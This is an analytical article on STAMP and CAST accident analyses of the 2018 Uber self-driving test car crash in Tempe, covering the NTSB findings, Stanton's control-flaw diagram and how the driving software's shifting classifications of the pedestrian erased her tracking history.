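# System-theoretic analyses of the 2018 Uber automated test vehicle fatality in Tempe, Arizona

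## The crash, its investigation and the method of system-theoretic accident analysis

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Press reports described her as the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for twenty months, and safety researchers have used it to try out their accident analysis methods.

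Accident analysis methods based on systems theory treat an accident as a breakdown of control somewhere in a system. In Tempe, that system ran from the driving software and the person behind the wheel up to the company and the state of Arizona. The underlying model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying it to past accidents.

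### The collision

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted it with an automated driving system (ADS) that was still in development, consisting of cameras, radar, a laser scanner and ATG's own driving software. The ADS did all the driving on routes ATG had mapped beforehand. A 44-year-old Uber employee, the operator (often called the safety driver), sat in the driver's seat to supervise the ADS and take over in an emergency.

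According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving up North Mill Avenue at 45 mph shortly before 10 p.m. It was on its second lap of a test loop and had been under computer control for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg, 49, was crossing from the median where there was no crosswalk.

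The ADS first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. When it recognised an emergency, it left the response to the operator, as designed. The car was slowing slightly, but only for a planned right turn at the next intersection. Its software responded to the hazard with a gentle slowdown that began 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the collision and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator was unhurt.

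### The NTSB and its documents

Congress requires the NTSB, an independent federal agency established in 1967, to investigate transport accidents, determine their probable causes and issue safety recommendations. The agency has no regulatory power and does not assign blame. Federal regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings without adverse parties, and a federal statute bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages from the accident. The courts were responsible for deciding guilt and liability for Herzberg's death. The board's six recommendations went to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and ATG, but it could not compel any of them to comply.

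The board's formal statement of probable cause named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS, and listed Uber, the state and Herzberg's own crossing as contributors. Legally, the statement is not a finding of guilt, though it is easily read as one.

The evidence was published in three stages, and their timing matters when reading the later analyses. A preliminary report in May 2018, two months after the crash, gave a few pages of early facts but no analysis or probable cause. The public docket opened in early November 2019 and contains the investigators' factual reports, including one on the vehicle's automation and another on the company's operations. The board adopted its final report, HAR-19/03, on 19 November 2019. It reissued the report in June 2020 to correct the title on one page, so citations dated 2020 refer to the same 2019 findings.

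Anyone who analysed the crash before the final report came out in November 2019 had to rely on the preliminary report and whatever the police, Uber and the press had made public. Stanton, a human factors engineer at the University of Southampton, applied eight methods to the crash, including CAST, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, published in March 2019. Where an analysis from that period conflicts with the final report, the first thing to check is whether the relevant facts were available to its author.

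### Accidents as chains of events

Most people explain an accident by telling what happened in order and stopping at the thing that went wrong, and for much of the twentieth century specialists did much the same. Stanton traces this habit to Heinrich's 1931 Domino Model, in which each event causes the next until somebody gets hurt. Methods from that tradition, such as fault tree analysis, break an accident into a sequence of parts. In his view, they tend to search for faulty components and emphasize human error.

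In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who developed STAMP, gives a typical example of a causal chain. Water gets into a tank and corrodes it, the metal weakens, and at a certain pressure the tank may explode. This is a good explanation, and it is useful because an engineer can break the chain at any link, for example by keeping the water out or fitting a relief valve.

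Models that treat an accident as a chain of failures have trouble explaining accidents in which no component failed. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded, and the movement produced spurious signals, which engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software treated them as a landing and shut down the descent engines. The craft crashed even though its legs worked and its software did what the specification required.

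One can still describe this as a chain of events, but the chain does not show what to repair. In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, and here nothing failed. More reliable legs and software would not have saved the spacecraft, because the loss came from an interaction between them that nobody had designed for. Leveson calls such losses component interaction accidents and argues that they are becoming more common as systems grow more complex. She gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance.

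*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises another of Leveson's criticisms of event chains, that focusing on them tends to isolate technical factors and operator errors and to overlook systemic factors that could help prevent the next accident. The factors an investigator finds depend partly on where the chain starts, and the event-chain model gives no rule for choosing that point. In the Tempe crash, a chain that starts with Herzberg stepping off the median runs through the radar, the classification software and the operator looking down, and ends at the operator. A chain that starts some months earlier, when ATG decided to put one operator in each car instead of two, shifts the focus to the company.

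### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson published STAMP in 2004 and described it in detail in her 2011 book. Stanton traces its theory to the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose 1997 framework held people at every level of a system responsible for its safety. Leveson acknowledges his influence.

She starts from the premise that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from the interactions of a system's parts and that no part has by itself. Inspecting a landing leg cannot show whether the lander is safe. Engineers and managers can, however, limit how the parts behave and interact. The basic unit of STAMP is therefore the safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to avoid a loss. For example, the lander must not hit the surface with more than a certain force, and a train's doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform. Accidents happen when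 the controls that should enforce such constraints are inadequate.

Leveson distinguishes a system's goals from the constraints on how it may achieve them. A chemical plant's goal is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison its neighbours. Goals can conflict with constraints, and constraints can conflict with each other. For example, train doors must stay shut between stations but must also open anywhere in an emergency. The goal of Uber's test programme was to develop an ADS, and one constraint was that the test cars keep a safe distance from people on the road.

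In Leveson's terms, a constraint can be enforced by passive or active controls. Passive controls, such as a fence or a hard hat, work simply by being there. Active controls require a person or machine to detect the hazard, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the loss occurs. Emergency braking is an active control whether software or a human does it. After the crash, Tempe added a passive control to the median on North Mill Avenue, where an X-shaped area of brick looked like a path and four signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing. The signs worked only if people read and obeyed them. The NTSB reports that the city doubled the number of signs and replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

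### The control loop

Active controls take the form of a loop, and a thermostat is a simple example. Suppose a greenhouse holds seedlings that die below 5°C and above 30°C. The safety constraint is that the air stays between those limits. The thermostat is the controller, and its two control actions are switching the heater on and switching it off. A thermometer supplies the feedback, which updates the process model, the controller's representation of the state of the thing it controls. In a thermostat, this model is little more than the latest reading and the designer's assumption that the reading holds for the whole greenhouse. The thermostat's rule is to switch the heater on below 18°C and off above 20°C.

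If somebody hangs the thermometer beside a cracked pane, it correctly reads 14°C, the temperature of the air there. The thermostat keeps the heater on, the middle of the greenhouse reaches 33°C and the seedlings die. Testing the thermometer, switch and heater individually would reveal no fault. The seedlings die because the thermostat's process model no longer matches conditions in the greenhouse.

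STAMP relies heavily on this mismatch to explain accidents. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, lists its main causes. A model can be wrong from the beginning, because of poor training if the controller is a person or flawed software if it is a machine. It can also become wrong later because feedback is incorrect, missing or late. Feedback was missing when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. In Leveson's account, the captain could not see the bow doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them, so he had to assume that the crew had shut them. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to shut them, was asleep in his cabin.

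A controller with an accurate model can still act badly if its decision rule is flawed. Sensors, brakes and valves can also break, and STAMP treats component failure as one cause among several.

When a controller does go wrong, the error takes one of a small number of forms. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) sets out the standard four, which come from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis technique that also rests on STAMP. They apply to anything that gives commands, as the greenhouse and a car both show:

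| Form of unsafe control action | Greenhouse heater | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the action leads to a hazard | The heater stays off during a frost | The car does not brake for a person in its lane |
| Giving the action leads to a hazard | The heater comes on in a heatwave | The car brakes hard on a motorway because of a shadow |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The heater comes on after the seedlings have frozen | The car brakes when it can no longer stop in time |
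| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The heater runs on past 30°C | The car releases the brakes with the person still in front of it |

The categories are not sharply separated. The ADS in Tempe ordered a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. An analyst could enter this in the third row, as braking that came too late, or in the first, because a gentle slowdown is no substitute for emergency braking. Entering it in the third row leads the analyst to examine the timing of the software's decision, while entering it in the first leads to the rule that prevented hard braking.

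### From one loop to a whole structure

Most systems that kill people have several layers of controllers, each controlling the layer below. In STAMP's terms, the NTSB's record describes four layers in Tempe. The ADS controlled the car. The operator supervised the ADS and could override it by steering or braking. ATG controlled the operator through training and written procedures, and it had video from inside the cars as feedback. Arizona set the conditions for testing on its roads. At the top layer, a control action might be a permit rule and the feedback an annual report, but the control loop is the same as a thermostat's. A state agency's process model is what its officials believe about the companies they oversee.

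When controllers are people or organisations, Leveson also describes the control loop in management terms. Each controller has responsibilities, needs enough authority to carry them out (its available control actions) and must be accountable, which requires feedback. A manager who is responsible for safety but cannot stop an unsafe test lacks a necessary control action. Her 2011 book also counts informal pressures, such as culture and individual self-interest, as controls alongside regulation and company policy.

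Leveson therefore defines risk in STAMP by how effectively the controls enforce the safety constraints, whereas engineers usually define it as the probability of a failure combined with the severity of its result. Leveson's definition suits an experimental system because nobody has the data to say how often new software will misjudge a pedestrian, but anyone can ask what would stop the car if it did. The drawback is that the definition does not produce a number, and two analysts who look at the same controls may well disagree about how strong they are.

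### The five steps of CAST

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, an MIT slide course, shows STPA and CAST as the two methods that apply STAMP. STPA is used to identify what could go wrong in a system, preferably before it is built, while CAST is used to analyze a single loss after it has happened. Leveson set out the CAST procedure in a *CAST Handbook* in 2019. Joel Parker Henderson, a software developer, has condensed it into an outline, Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, which gives the five steps below. Leveson's example of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, helps to illustrate them.

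The first step is to assemble the basic information. The analyst decides where the system ends, describes the loss, names the hazard (the dangerous state that made the loss possible) and writes down the constraints that should have prevented it. The analyst then describes the events without drawing conclusions or assigning blame. An account of the Tempe crash would say that the operator looked towards the console, not that she failed to watch the road, because the second wording already judges her. The first step also covers the physical equipment. At Moerdijk, workers were restarting a reactor after a stop to replace its catalyst and were warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The trapped gas raised the pressure faster than the relief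 devices could handle, and the reactor exploded even though every protective device had worked as designed.

Next the analyst models the control structure that was supposed to prevent this kind of accident. For the Shell Moerdijk accident, Leveson's diagram has four groups of controls: the physical design, the operators and their automated control system, company management, and the Dutch regulators. The diagram should show the controls that existed on the day of the accident. Gaps in it are also evidence, because a missing arrow from a lower layer to a higher one means that someone was making decisions without feedback.

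In the third step, the analyst examines each component of the structure to find out why it did not prevent the loss. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, lists what to record for each component, namely its responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context in which it acted and the flaws in its process model, called a mental model when the controller is a person. This step takes up most of a CAST analysis. At the level above the operators at Moerdijk, for instance, Leveson finds that the work instructions for the restart were written by operators who lacked the experience to do so, and that no safety engineer reviewed them. Higher up, regulators used their annual inspections mainly to check that the company had the right documents, and made a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

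The fourth step looks at the structure as a whole, because reviewing components one by one can miss problems between them. The handbook's outline lists communication and coordination, safety culture, economic pressure, the company's safety information system, and changes over time. Changes over time were central at Moerdijk. Shell had once established scientifically that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again. The new composition had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, though without an explosion, and Leveson asks whether that knowledge ever reached the people who analysed the hazards at Moerdijk.

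The last step is to recommend improvements. According to Ecosyste.ms, the handbook also requires that someone be responsible for carrying out each recommendation and that there be a way to check afterwards whether it strengthened the controls.

### Why an action made sense at the time

CAST's defining question comes in its third step. For every controller, the analyst has to explain why the people involved did what they did and why they thought it was the right thing to do. The reason for asking is practical.

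The Moerdijk operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, did not respond to alarms, and did not use the manual trip switches. Leveson remarks that most accident reports would label this as failure and stop there. But nobody had trained these operators to start up the plant, and they thought alarms and pressure swings were normal during a restart. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor seemed to them to be warming too slowly. Like everyone else at the plant, they believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. Adding heat was reasonable given what they knew. Firing them would have changed very little, since their replacements would have had the same displays, instructions and false belief.

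Once the outcome of an accident is known, the warning signs stand out and it becomes hard to see how else they could have been read. According to Ecosyste.ms, the handbook says that an explanation containing "should have", "could have" or "if only" probably reflects hindsight bias. Blame also hampers an investigation, because people who expect punishment hide information that investigators need.

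The principle that people's actions made sense to them at the time is harder to apply to Tempe than to Moerdijk. The Moerdijk operators were at least trying to run the reactor, whereas the Uber operator had a television show on her phone when ATG's procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel. Looking away can still have made sense to her without being justified, and the fact that she broke the most basic rule of her job does not explain why she did. CAST would have the analyst ask what the job was like after many hours in which the car needed no help, what she believed the ADS would do by itself, and whether she had any reason to expect that someone would notice she was looking away. The analyst would also ask about people whose decisions a chain of events seldom includes, such as why managers thought one operator per car was sufficient and why Arizona's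 officials thought their rules were enough. An analyst who tries to understand the operator's reasons but not the managers' only shifts the blame to the managers.

An obvious objection to CAST is that an analyst who finds every action understandable and every layer at fault never has to identify what mattered most. The handbook's outline openly accepts part of this, telling analysts not to assume that an accident has one root cause or a few "probable causes", whereas Congress requires the NTSB to determine probable cause. A long list of weak controls is probably more useful than a short one for designing improvements. It is less useful to a regulator with money to fix two things this year, and none of the five steps ranks the items.

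There is also little hard evidence that the approach finds more than other methods do. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons exist between STPA and HAZOP, a method long established in the process industries that searches for deviations from intended operation. The best one she knows of involved a gas-cleaning system at a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team reviewed the system before it went into service and recommended 436 actions, but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An expert STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analysed the same system. Leveson, who has a stake in the result, presents the comparison as favourable to STPA. The comparison also bears only on STPA, whose predictions can be checked against an incident hidden from the analysts. An analysis after the fact can't be checked this way, so it is much harder to show that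 a CAST account of an accident is right than that an STPA prediction was.

A CAST analysis is also limited by the questions investigators asked at the time. In Leveson's opinion, the Dutch investigators at Moerdijk went well beyond listing failures, but their report does not explain why the plant's designers left the operators without automated help during a restart. She writes that the investigators could have asked the designers why if they had taken a control view from the start. Anyone who applies CAST to Tempe from published documents works under the same limit. The NTSB's investigators could question Uber and the state, but a later analyst has only the answers they wrote down, and an analyst in March 2019 did not yet have most of those.

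## Published STAMP and CAST reconstructions of the crash

Searches of English, Chinese and Japanese sources turned up one published STAMP-CAST analysis of the Tempe crash. It is in an appendix to Stanton's March 2019 study for the RAC Foundation, a British charity that researches road transport, and consists of a diagram and about 300 words.

Stanton starts with the control structure and does not state the hazard or the system-level safety constraints, which come first in CAST. The NTSB does not use CAST, so it had no reason to state them in that form either. An analyst can derive both from the NTSB's record by following CAST's first steps. Without them, it is hard to tell whether Stanton's list of control flaws is complete.

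### The hazard, the constraints and the control structure

The loss was Herzberg's death. The hazard was that a test car driving itself on a public road came closer to a person in its path than was safe at its speed. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres every second, so a safe distance does not stay safe for long. Four constraints follow:

1. A test car must keep enough distance from people to stop or steer clear of them, wherever on the road they are.
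2. If the car loses that distance, the software, a backup system or the operator must detect this and brake or steer in time to prevent a collision or soften it.
3. While the ADS is driving, someone or something that can act in an emergency must be watching the road at every moment.
4. The company must find out when one of these safeguards is not working, and must change or stop the tests until it does.

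The rule about distance has to cover people outside crosswalks. Tempe would hardly have put no-crossing signs on the median if nobody crossed there.

According to the NTSB, the ADS was tracking Herzberg but left emergencies to the operator. The operator could have braked at any time but was not watching the road, despite a rule requiring it.

The NTSB's facts also add detail to the control structure, which runs from the ADS and the operator up to ATG and the state. The Volvo had another automatic controller, City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake in an emergency but was off whenever the ADS was driving. The operator got feedback from the view through the windscreen, the car's movement and a display on the centre console.

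At ATG, supervisors controlled the operators, and engineers controlled the ADS by deciding what it should do when it detected an emergency. The engineers learned how it performed from test-drive data. Each group's decisions relied on the other's, because leaving emergencies to the operator was only safe if the supervisors could make sure she was watching. Uber's managers, who were above both groups, controlled money, deadlines and staffing and depended on what people lower down told them.

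Outside the company, Arizona could permit testing, attach conditions or withdraw its permission, and its only feedback was what it required companies to report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets binding federal safety standards for vehicles, but it had published only voluntary guidance on automated driving. Standards bodies such as the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have no enforcement power, so their technical standards become controls only when a company adopts them or a regulator requires them. The city of Tempe was responsible for the median and its signs.

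### Stanton's evidence

Stanton analysed the crash because the RAC Foundation had asked him to recommend a method for investigating road collisions. In June 2018 the British government had announced £480,000 for the foundation to try out new methods. Stanton compared eight, including STAMP-CAST, and recommended AcciMap, which charts the decisions and events behind an accident by organisational level.

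Stanton relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, including an Arizona newspaper's timeline of the night and an article that drew on a former Uber backup driver. These sources described the operator's actions in some detail. She arrived for work at 18:30, left the garage at 21:14 and switched the car to automated mode at 21:39. Tempe police counted 204 downward looks over 11.8 miles and calculated that her eyes were off the road for 6 minutes 47 seconds, more than a quarter of the time it took to drive that distance. Police also alleged that she was streaming a television show, which she disputed. Stanton had much less information about how ATG supervised its operators or what Arizona's officials knew.

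He warned that details might change as the investigation went on, but argued that new facts were unlikely to alter the comparison of methods. He is probably right about the comparison, though new facts could still alter the individual flaws in his diagram.

### The control flaws, level by level

Stanton's diagram has seven levels, from the international context down to the road, with at least one control flaw at each. The wording of the flaws below is condensed, and "control action" stands for his label "inappropriate, missing or ineffective control action" and its shorter variants.

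| Level | Flaw | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| International context | Volvo allowed Uber to disable City Safety | Control action |
| International context | There were no international standards for vehicle automation | Control action |
| Federal and state government | There were no regulations for testing automated vehicles | Control action |
| Federal and state government | There was no risk assessment for such testing | Unidentified hazard |
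| Agencies and industry associations | SAE had no standards for testing vehicle automation | Control action |
| Agencies and industry associations | The local council's paved median looked like a pedestrian crossing | Not provided through system design |
| Company (Uber) | Training and procedures were too weak to keep drivers off their phones | Control action |
| Company (Uber) | Uber decided to disable City Safety | Unidentified hazard |
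| Local management and supervision | Police did not detect and arrest Herzberg, who was under the influence of drugs | Failure to enforce constraints |
| Operating process (driver and vehicle) | The driver got no warning of the pedestrian | Communications failure |
| Operating process (driver and vehicle) | Nobody braked | Control action |
| Operating process (driver and vehicle) | Automatic emergency braking was off | Control action |
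| Operating environment | The pedestrian did not obey the sign | Control action |
| Operating environment | The software at first misclassified the pedestrian | Unidentified hazard |

Stanton's analysis describes Volvo's flaw in two ways. The text of the RAC Foundation study says Volvo "did not prevent" Uber from disabling City Safety, but according to its diagram and the text of the later journal version, Volvo allowed it. The first wording may simply mean that the car had no lock on the function, while the second suggests that Volvo knew and agreed. Stanton gives no specific evidence for either. A fuller CAST analysis would examine what Volvo knew about Uber's plans for the cars and whether it had any say in them.

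At the government levels, Stanton mostly finds that regulations, risk assessment and standards were missing. In CAST, such gaps count as findings, but they explain little until the analyst asks why nobody filled them. Stanton partly answers this elsewhere in the study. Uber had first planned to test in California, where regulators required permits and revoked the cars' registrations when Uber refused to get them. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to come to his state, and Stanton thinks the governor probably had economic growth in mind.

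The diagram includes California's regulators but lists no flaw for them. Their permit rule worked as a control, and Uber moved to Arizona, where the rule did not apply. A diagram with a single hierarchy of authority cannot easily show a company choosing between two. Stanton lists the assumption of hierarchy among the method's limitations.

The analysis lists Uber's decision to disable City Safety as an unidentified hazard, but that label is debatable. Stanton reports in his background chapter that the engineers switched the system off because false detections could make the car brake erratically, making the ride uncomfortable and unpredictable. An analyst would want to know whether they also considered what would then stop the car in a real emergency, and who they thought would do it. Stanton also confuses matters by saying that Uber's training did not guard against engineers disabling the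 system, which treats a design decision as a lapse in discipline.

The police flaw is the oddest entry. It appears only in the diagram, which calls Herzberg a "cyclist" although she was on foot. Nothing in the study suggests that officers had encountered her that night, and the police had no part in controlling Uber's tests. The flaw amounts to the claim that Herzberg would have lived if she had been arrested before the crash, which is true of many accident victims and does not help anyone design a safer test programme. Uber's supervisors, who were responsible for the operator, are on the same level of the diagram, but no label mentions them.

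The STAMP-CAST analysis gives the operator surprisingly little attention, considering that the NTSB later put her first in its probable cause. According to the labels around her, nobody braked and she got no warning. The analysis lists her phone as part of the operating environment, along with the weather and the road signs. Stanton discusses why she might have been watching a show, citing eight-hour shifts, repetitive work, being alone in the car and complacency about the automation. This discussion is in his fault tree, but it belongs in the STAMP-CAST analysis.

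Stanton gives context for Herzberg's crossing, which he does not do for the actions of the engineers, the supervisors or the operator. He classes her flaw as an ineffective control action, but adds that she probably did not obey the sign because the walkway lay on her preferred route, the sign was small and visibility at night was low. This is close to what a CAST analysis should include.

### Control rather than feedback

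Stanton concludes that the failures occurred at every level and had "to do mainly with control rather than feedback", meaning that missing or weak rules, commands and safeguards were a bigger problem than information that failed to get back to decision-makers.

The distinction rests on a table of control flaws that he adapted from Leveson's book. The table has three classes:

- *Inadequate enforcement of constraints* includes hazards that nobody identified, decision rules that do not enforce the constraint, and poor coordination between controllers.
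- *Inadequate execution* applies when a controller gives a command but it gets lost, arrives late or reaches an actuator that does not work properly.
- *Inadequate or missing feedback* includes information that the designers never provided for, as well as information that is late, wrong or lost on the way, and poor coordination again.

Stanton calls the entries within each class "hazards", a looser use of the word than Leveson's.

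Twelve of the fourteen flaws in the diagram have control-side labels. The missing warning is labeled a communication flaw, which the table lists under both execution and feedback, so it could count as either. The median's label is the only one listed solely under feedback, and it fits poorly, because the median's path misleads pedestrians but does not deprive the council of information.

The number of flaws in each category depends partly on how they are labelled. Stanton classes the misclassification of Herzberg as an unidentified hazard, but it could reasonably count as wrong information from the sensing side of the control loop, which his table treats as feedback. The flaws he could not have known about matter more than the labelling. In March 2019 an outsider could see that Arizona had few rules, but not what ATG's supervisors learned about their operators, so the available evidence favoured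 a conclusion about control rather than feedback.

### How deep the analysis goes

Stanton describes a STAMP-CAST analysis as producing a control structure and then a more detailed analysis of key personnel chosen from it. The published Tempe analysis has only the control structure. Stanton also says the method has a category for flaws in a person's mental model, but the diagram never uses it and the adapted table has no entry for it. The analysis therefore does not cover what the operator believed the ADS would do or what the engineers believed the operator would do.

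A STAMP-CAST analysis should also end in remedies, but the study's recommendations, such as two people in each car and fences on central reservations, come from its AcciMap analysis. In fairness, Stanton had eight methods to cover and cites Leveson's work from 2004 and 2011, not the *CAST Handbook*, which appeared in 2019. The STAMP-CAST analysis is best read as showing what a STAMP diagram of the crash would look like.

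Later in 2019, Stanton, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Maggie Stanton published a version of the comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Safety Science*. The STAMP-CAST analysis moved to the supplementary material and is nearly word for word the same, apart from the change about Volvo, so it should not count as a second reconstruction. The article still describes the NTSB's investigation as ongoing, so it adds no new evidence. It mentions that some users of STAMP-CAST add causal loop diagrams, which show how pressures reinforce or dampen one another over time, to trace how a system drifts from safe to unsafe. The Tempe analysis does not include such a diagram, although one would suit ATG's move from two operators to a single operator.

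The lack of other attempts is a little surprising, given how widely people use the method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists CAST investigations of NASA failures, the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, describes a workshop talk in which the carmaker Renault extended CAST to analyse a Tesla crash. Talks like that one may never become papers, and the searches did not cover the archive of MIT's STAMP Workshop, which could well contain an analysis of the Tempe crash.

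Researchers have used the NTSB's final report to reexamine the crash with other methods. *What's my role?* (2024), for example, models who was responsible for what, using that report and Uber's later account of its safety improvements. CAST also records responsibilities, but the paper does not present its model as a STAMP analysis.

### What the final record changed

The NTSB adopted its final report eight months after Stanton's study came out, and the report changes several of the facts behind his diagram.

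Stanton calls the crossing point unlit, although five of the six street lights were working. He may still be right that the signs were small and unlit, but darkness is a weaker explanation for the other failures. He also says the operator looked up half a second before impact, whereas the NTSB puts it at about one second.

Stanton describes a single emergency braking system that Uber had disabled. The final record shows two separate functions, Volvo's City Safety, which was off, and the ADS's own braking, which action suppression delayed for one second. This is the most serious of the corrections for a control analysis, because the two functions had different designers and need different repairs. Leaving the car's built-in safety systems on, as Stanton recommends, would not have changed the action suppression rule in Uber's software.

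Finally, he lists three classifications of Herzberg (unknown object, car and bicycle), but the record shows that the software changed its classification many more times. He calls the software's flaw "early misclassification" and writes elsewhere in the study that the automation identified the pedestrian on its third attempt. According to the NTSB, it never identified her as a pedestrian.

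## How the software misjudged the pedestrian's path

Stanton attributed the software's part in the crash to early misclassification. The NTSB's later record shows that the ADS also kept discarding the evidence of which way Herzberg was walking, so it kept calculating that she would stay out of the car's path.

Sensors supplied the feedback in the control loop between the ADS and the car, and the control actions were steering, accelerating and braking. The process model was the ADS's computed representation of the road. Leveson notes that a program's process model may simply be a set of software variables. The variables that mattered for each object near the car were its position, class and predicted path. Stanton's CAST diagram does not cover these variables, but the NTSB documented them closely enough for an analyst to apply CAST's questions to its record.

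### Sensors, classes and goals

The ADS used lidar, radar and cameras to detect distant objects. A single roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, had a range of just over 100 metres in every direction. Eight radars, which do the same with radio waves, switched between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wide one reaching 65. The final report lists 11 cameras, while the NTSB's factual *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 10. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness hardly affects them.

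When a sensor detected an object, the ADS tracked it, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It combined data from all three sensor systems, giving some tracking methods priority over others and recent detections priority over older ones.

The ADS then used the object's goal and tracking history to predict where it would go. The goal was what an object of that class typically does. For a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane, the goal was normally to move along that lane with the traffic. The tracking history was the list of places where the ADS had already detected the object. The ADS used both to generate several possible trajectories, which it updated with each new position. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the ADS changed its motion plan or started to avoid the hazard, and otherwise it carried on.

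This works well for a car that the software consistently recognises as a car. The software applied different rules to Herzberg, because it did not classify her consistently.

When the ADS changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history and in effect treated it as new. The NTSB describes this rule but not ATG's reason for it. ATG may have had a sensible reason, since positions recorded under a wrong label might belong to something else, for instance when two objects pass close together, and a false track could make the car swerve unnecessarily. An investigator using CAST would ask the designers for their reason, but the published record does not contain their answer.

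The ADS assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, because it could not predict where an unknown object would typically go. It treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This rule suits a mattress that has fallen off a truck, but it works poorly for moving objects that the software has failed to recognise.

The ADS assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it did not predict by default that they would cross. It could still predict a crossing from the speed and direction it had observed, but only while it continued to detect the person and classify them as a pedestrian.

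### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB built its timeline from the ADS's recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings, which ATG provided. In the table, "left lane" means the left through lane, next to the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
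| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times (lidar) | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
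| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Plan no longer possible; recognises an emergency and begins action suppression |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Ends action suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The ADS first lost information about Herzberg when detection passed from radar to lidar. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 107 metres, and estimated her speed. At 5.2 seconds she was roughly 99 metres away, within the lidar's range, and the lidar detected her too. The ADS treated this detection as a new object with no history, so it could not determine her speed and made no further use of the radar's estimate.

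After that, each time the label changed, the ADS predicted that she would stay where she was. Whenever the label then stayed the same, the ADS had some history and a goal to work with, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Both predictions were wrong, and neither put her in the car's path, so they triggered no response for 4.1 seconds, while the car covered about 80 metres.

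The speeds fall near the end of the table because the ADS had planned at 3.6 seconds to slow down for a right turn. At 1.2 seconds it recognized an emergency because the pedestrian was by then in the car's lane, not because it understood her movement any better. It had again classified her as a bicycle and again had no history for her.

Older versions of this sequence still circulate. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the architecture of autonomous vehicles, puts the first detection at 6 seconds before impact, lists the labels in order as unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and puts the decision that the car had to brake at 1.3 seconds before impact. The differences of tenths of a second hardly matter, but a list of three labels, like Stanton's, leaves out the repeated switching that erased the tracking history.

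### What her positions would have shown

A worked example makes the cost of that rule visible. The NTSB's measurements are good enough to estimate where Herzberg was at three moments. At the crash site the northbound road is 15.5 metres wide. Two through lanes of about 4.1 metres each and a bicycle lane of 1.2 metres leave some 6 metres next to the median, where the left-turn lanes begin. That gives these positions:

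| Seconds before impact | Where the NTSB places her | Distance from the median kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Middle of the area where the left-turn lanes form | 3.0 m |
| 3.9 | Just inside the left through lane | 6.0 m |
| 1.5 | Partly in the car's lane | 10.2 m |

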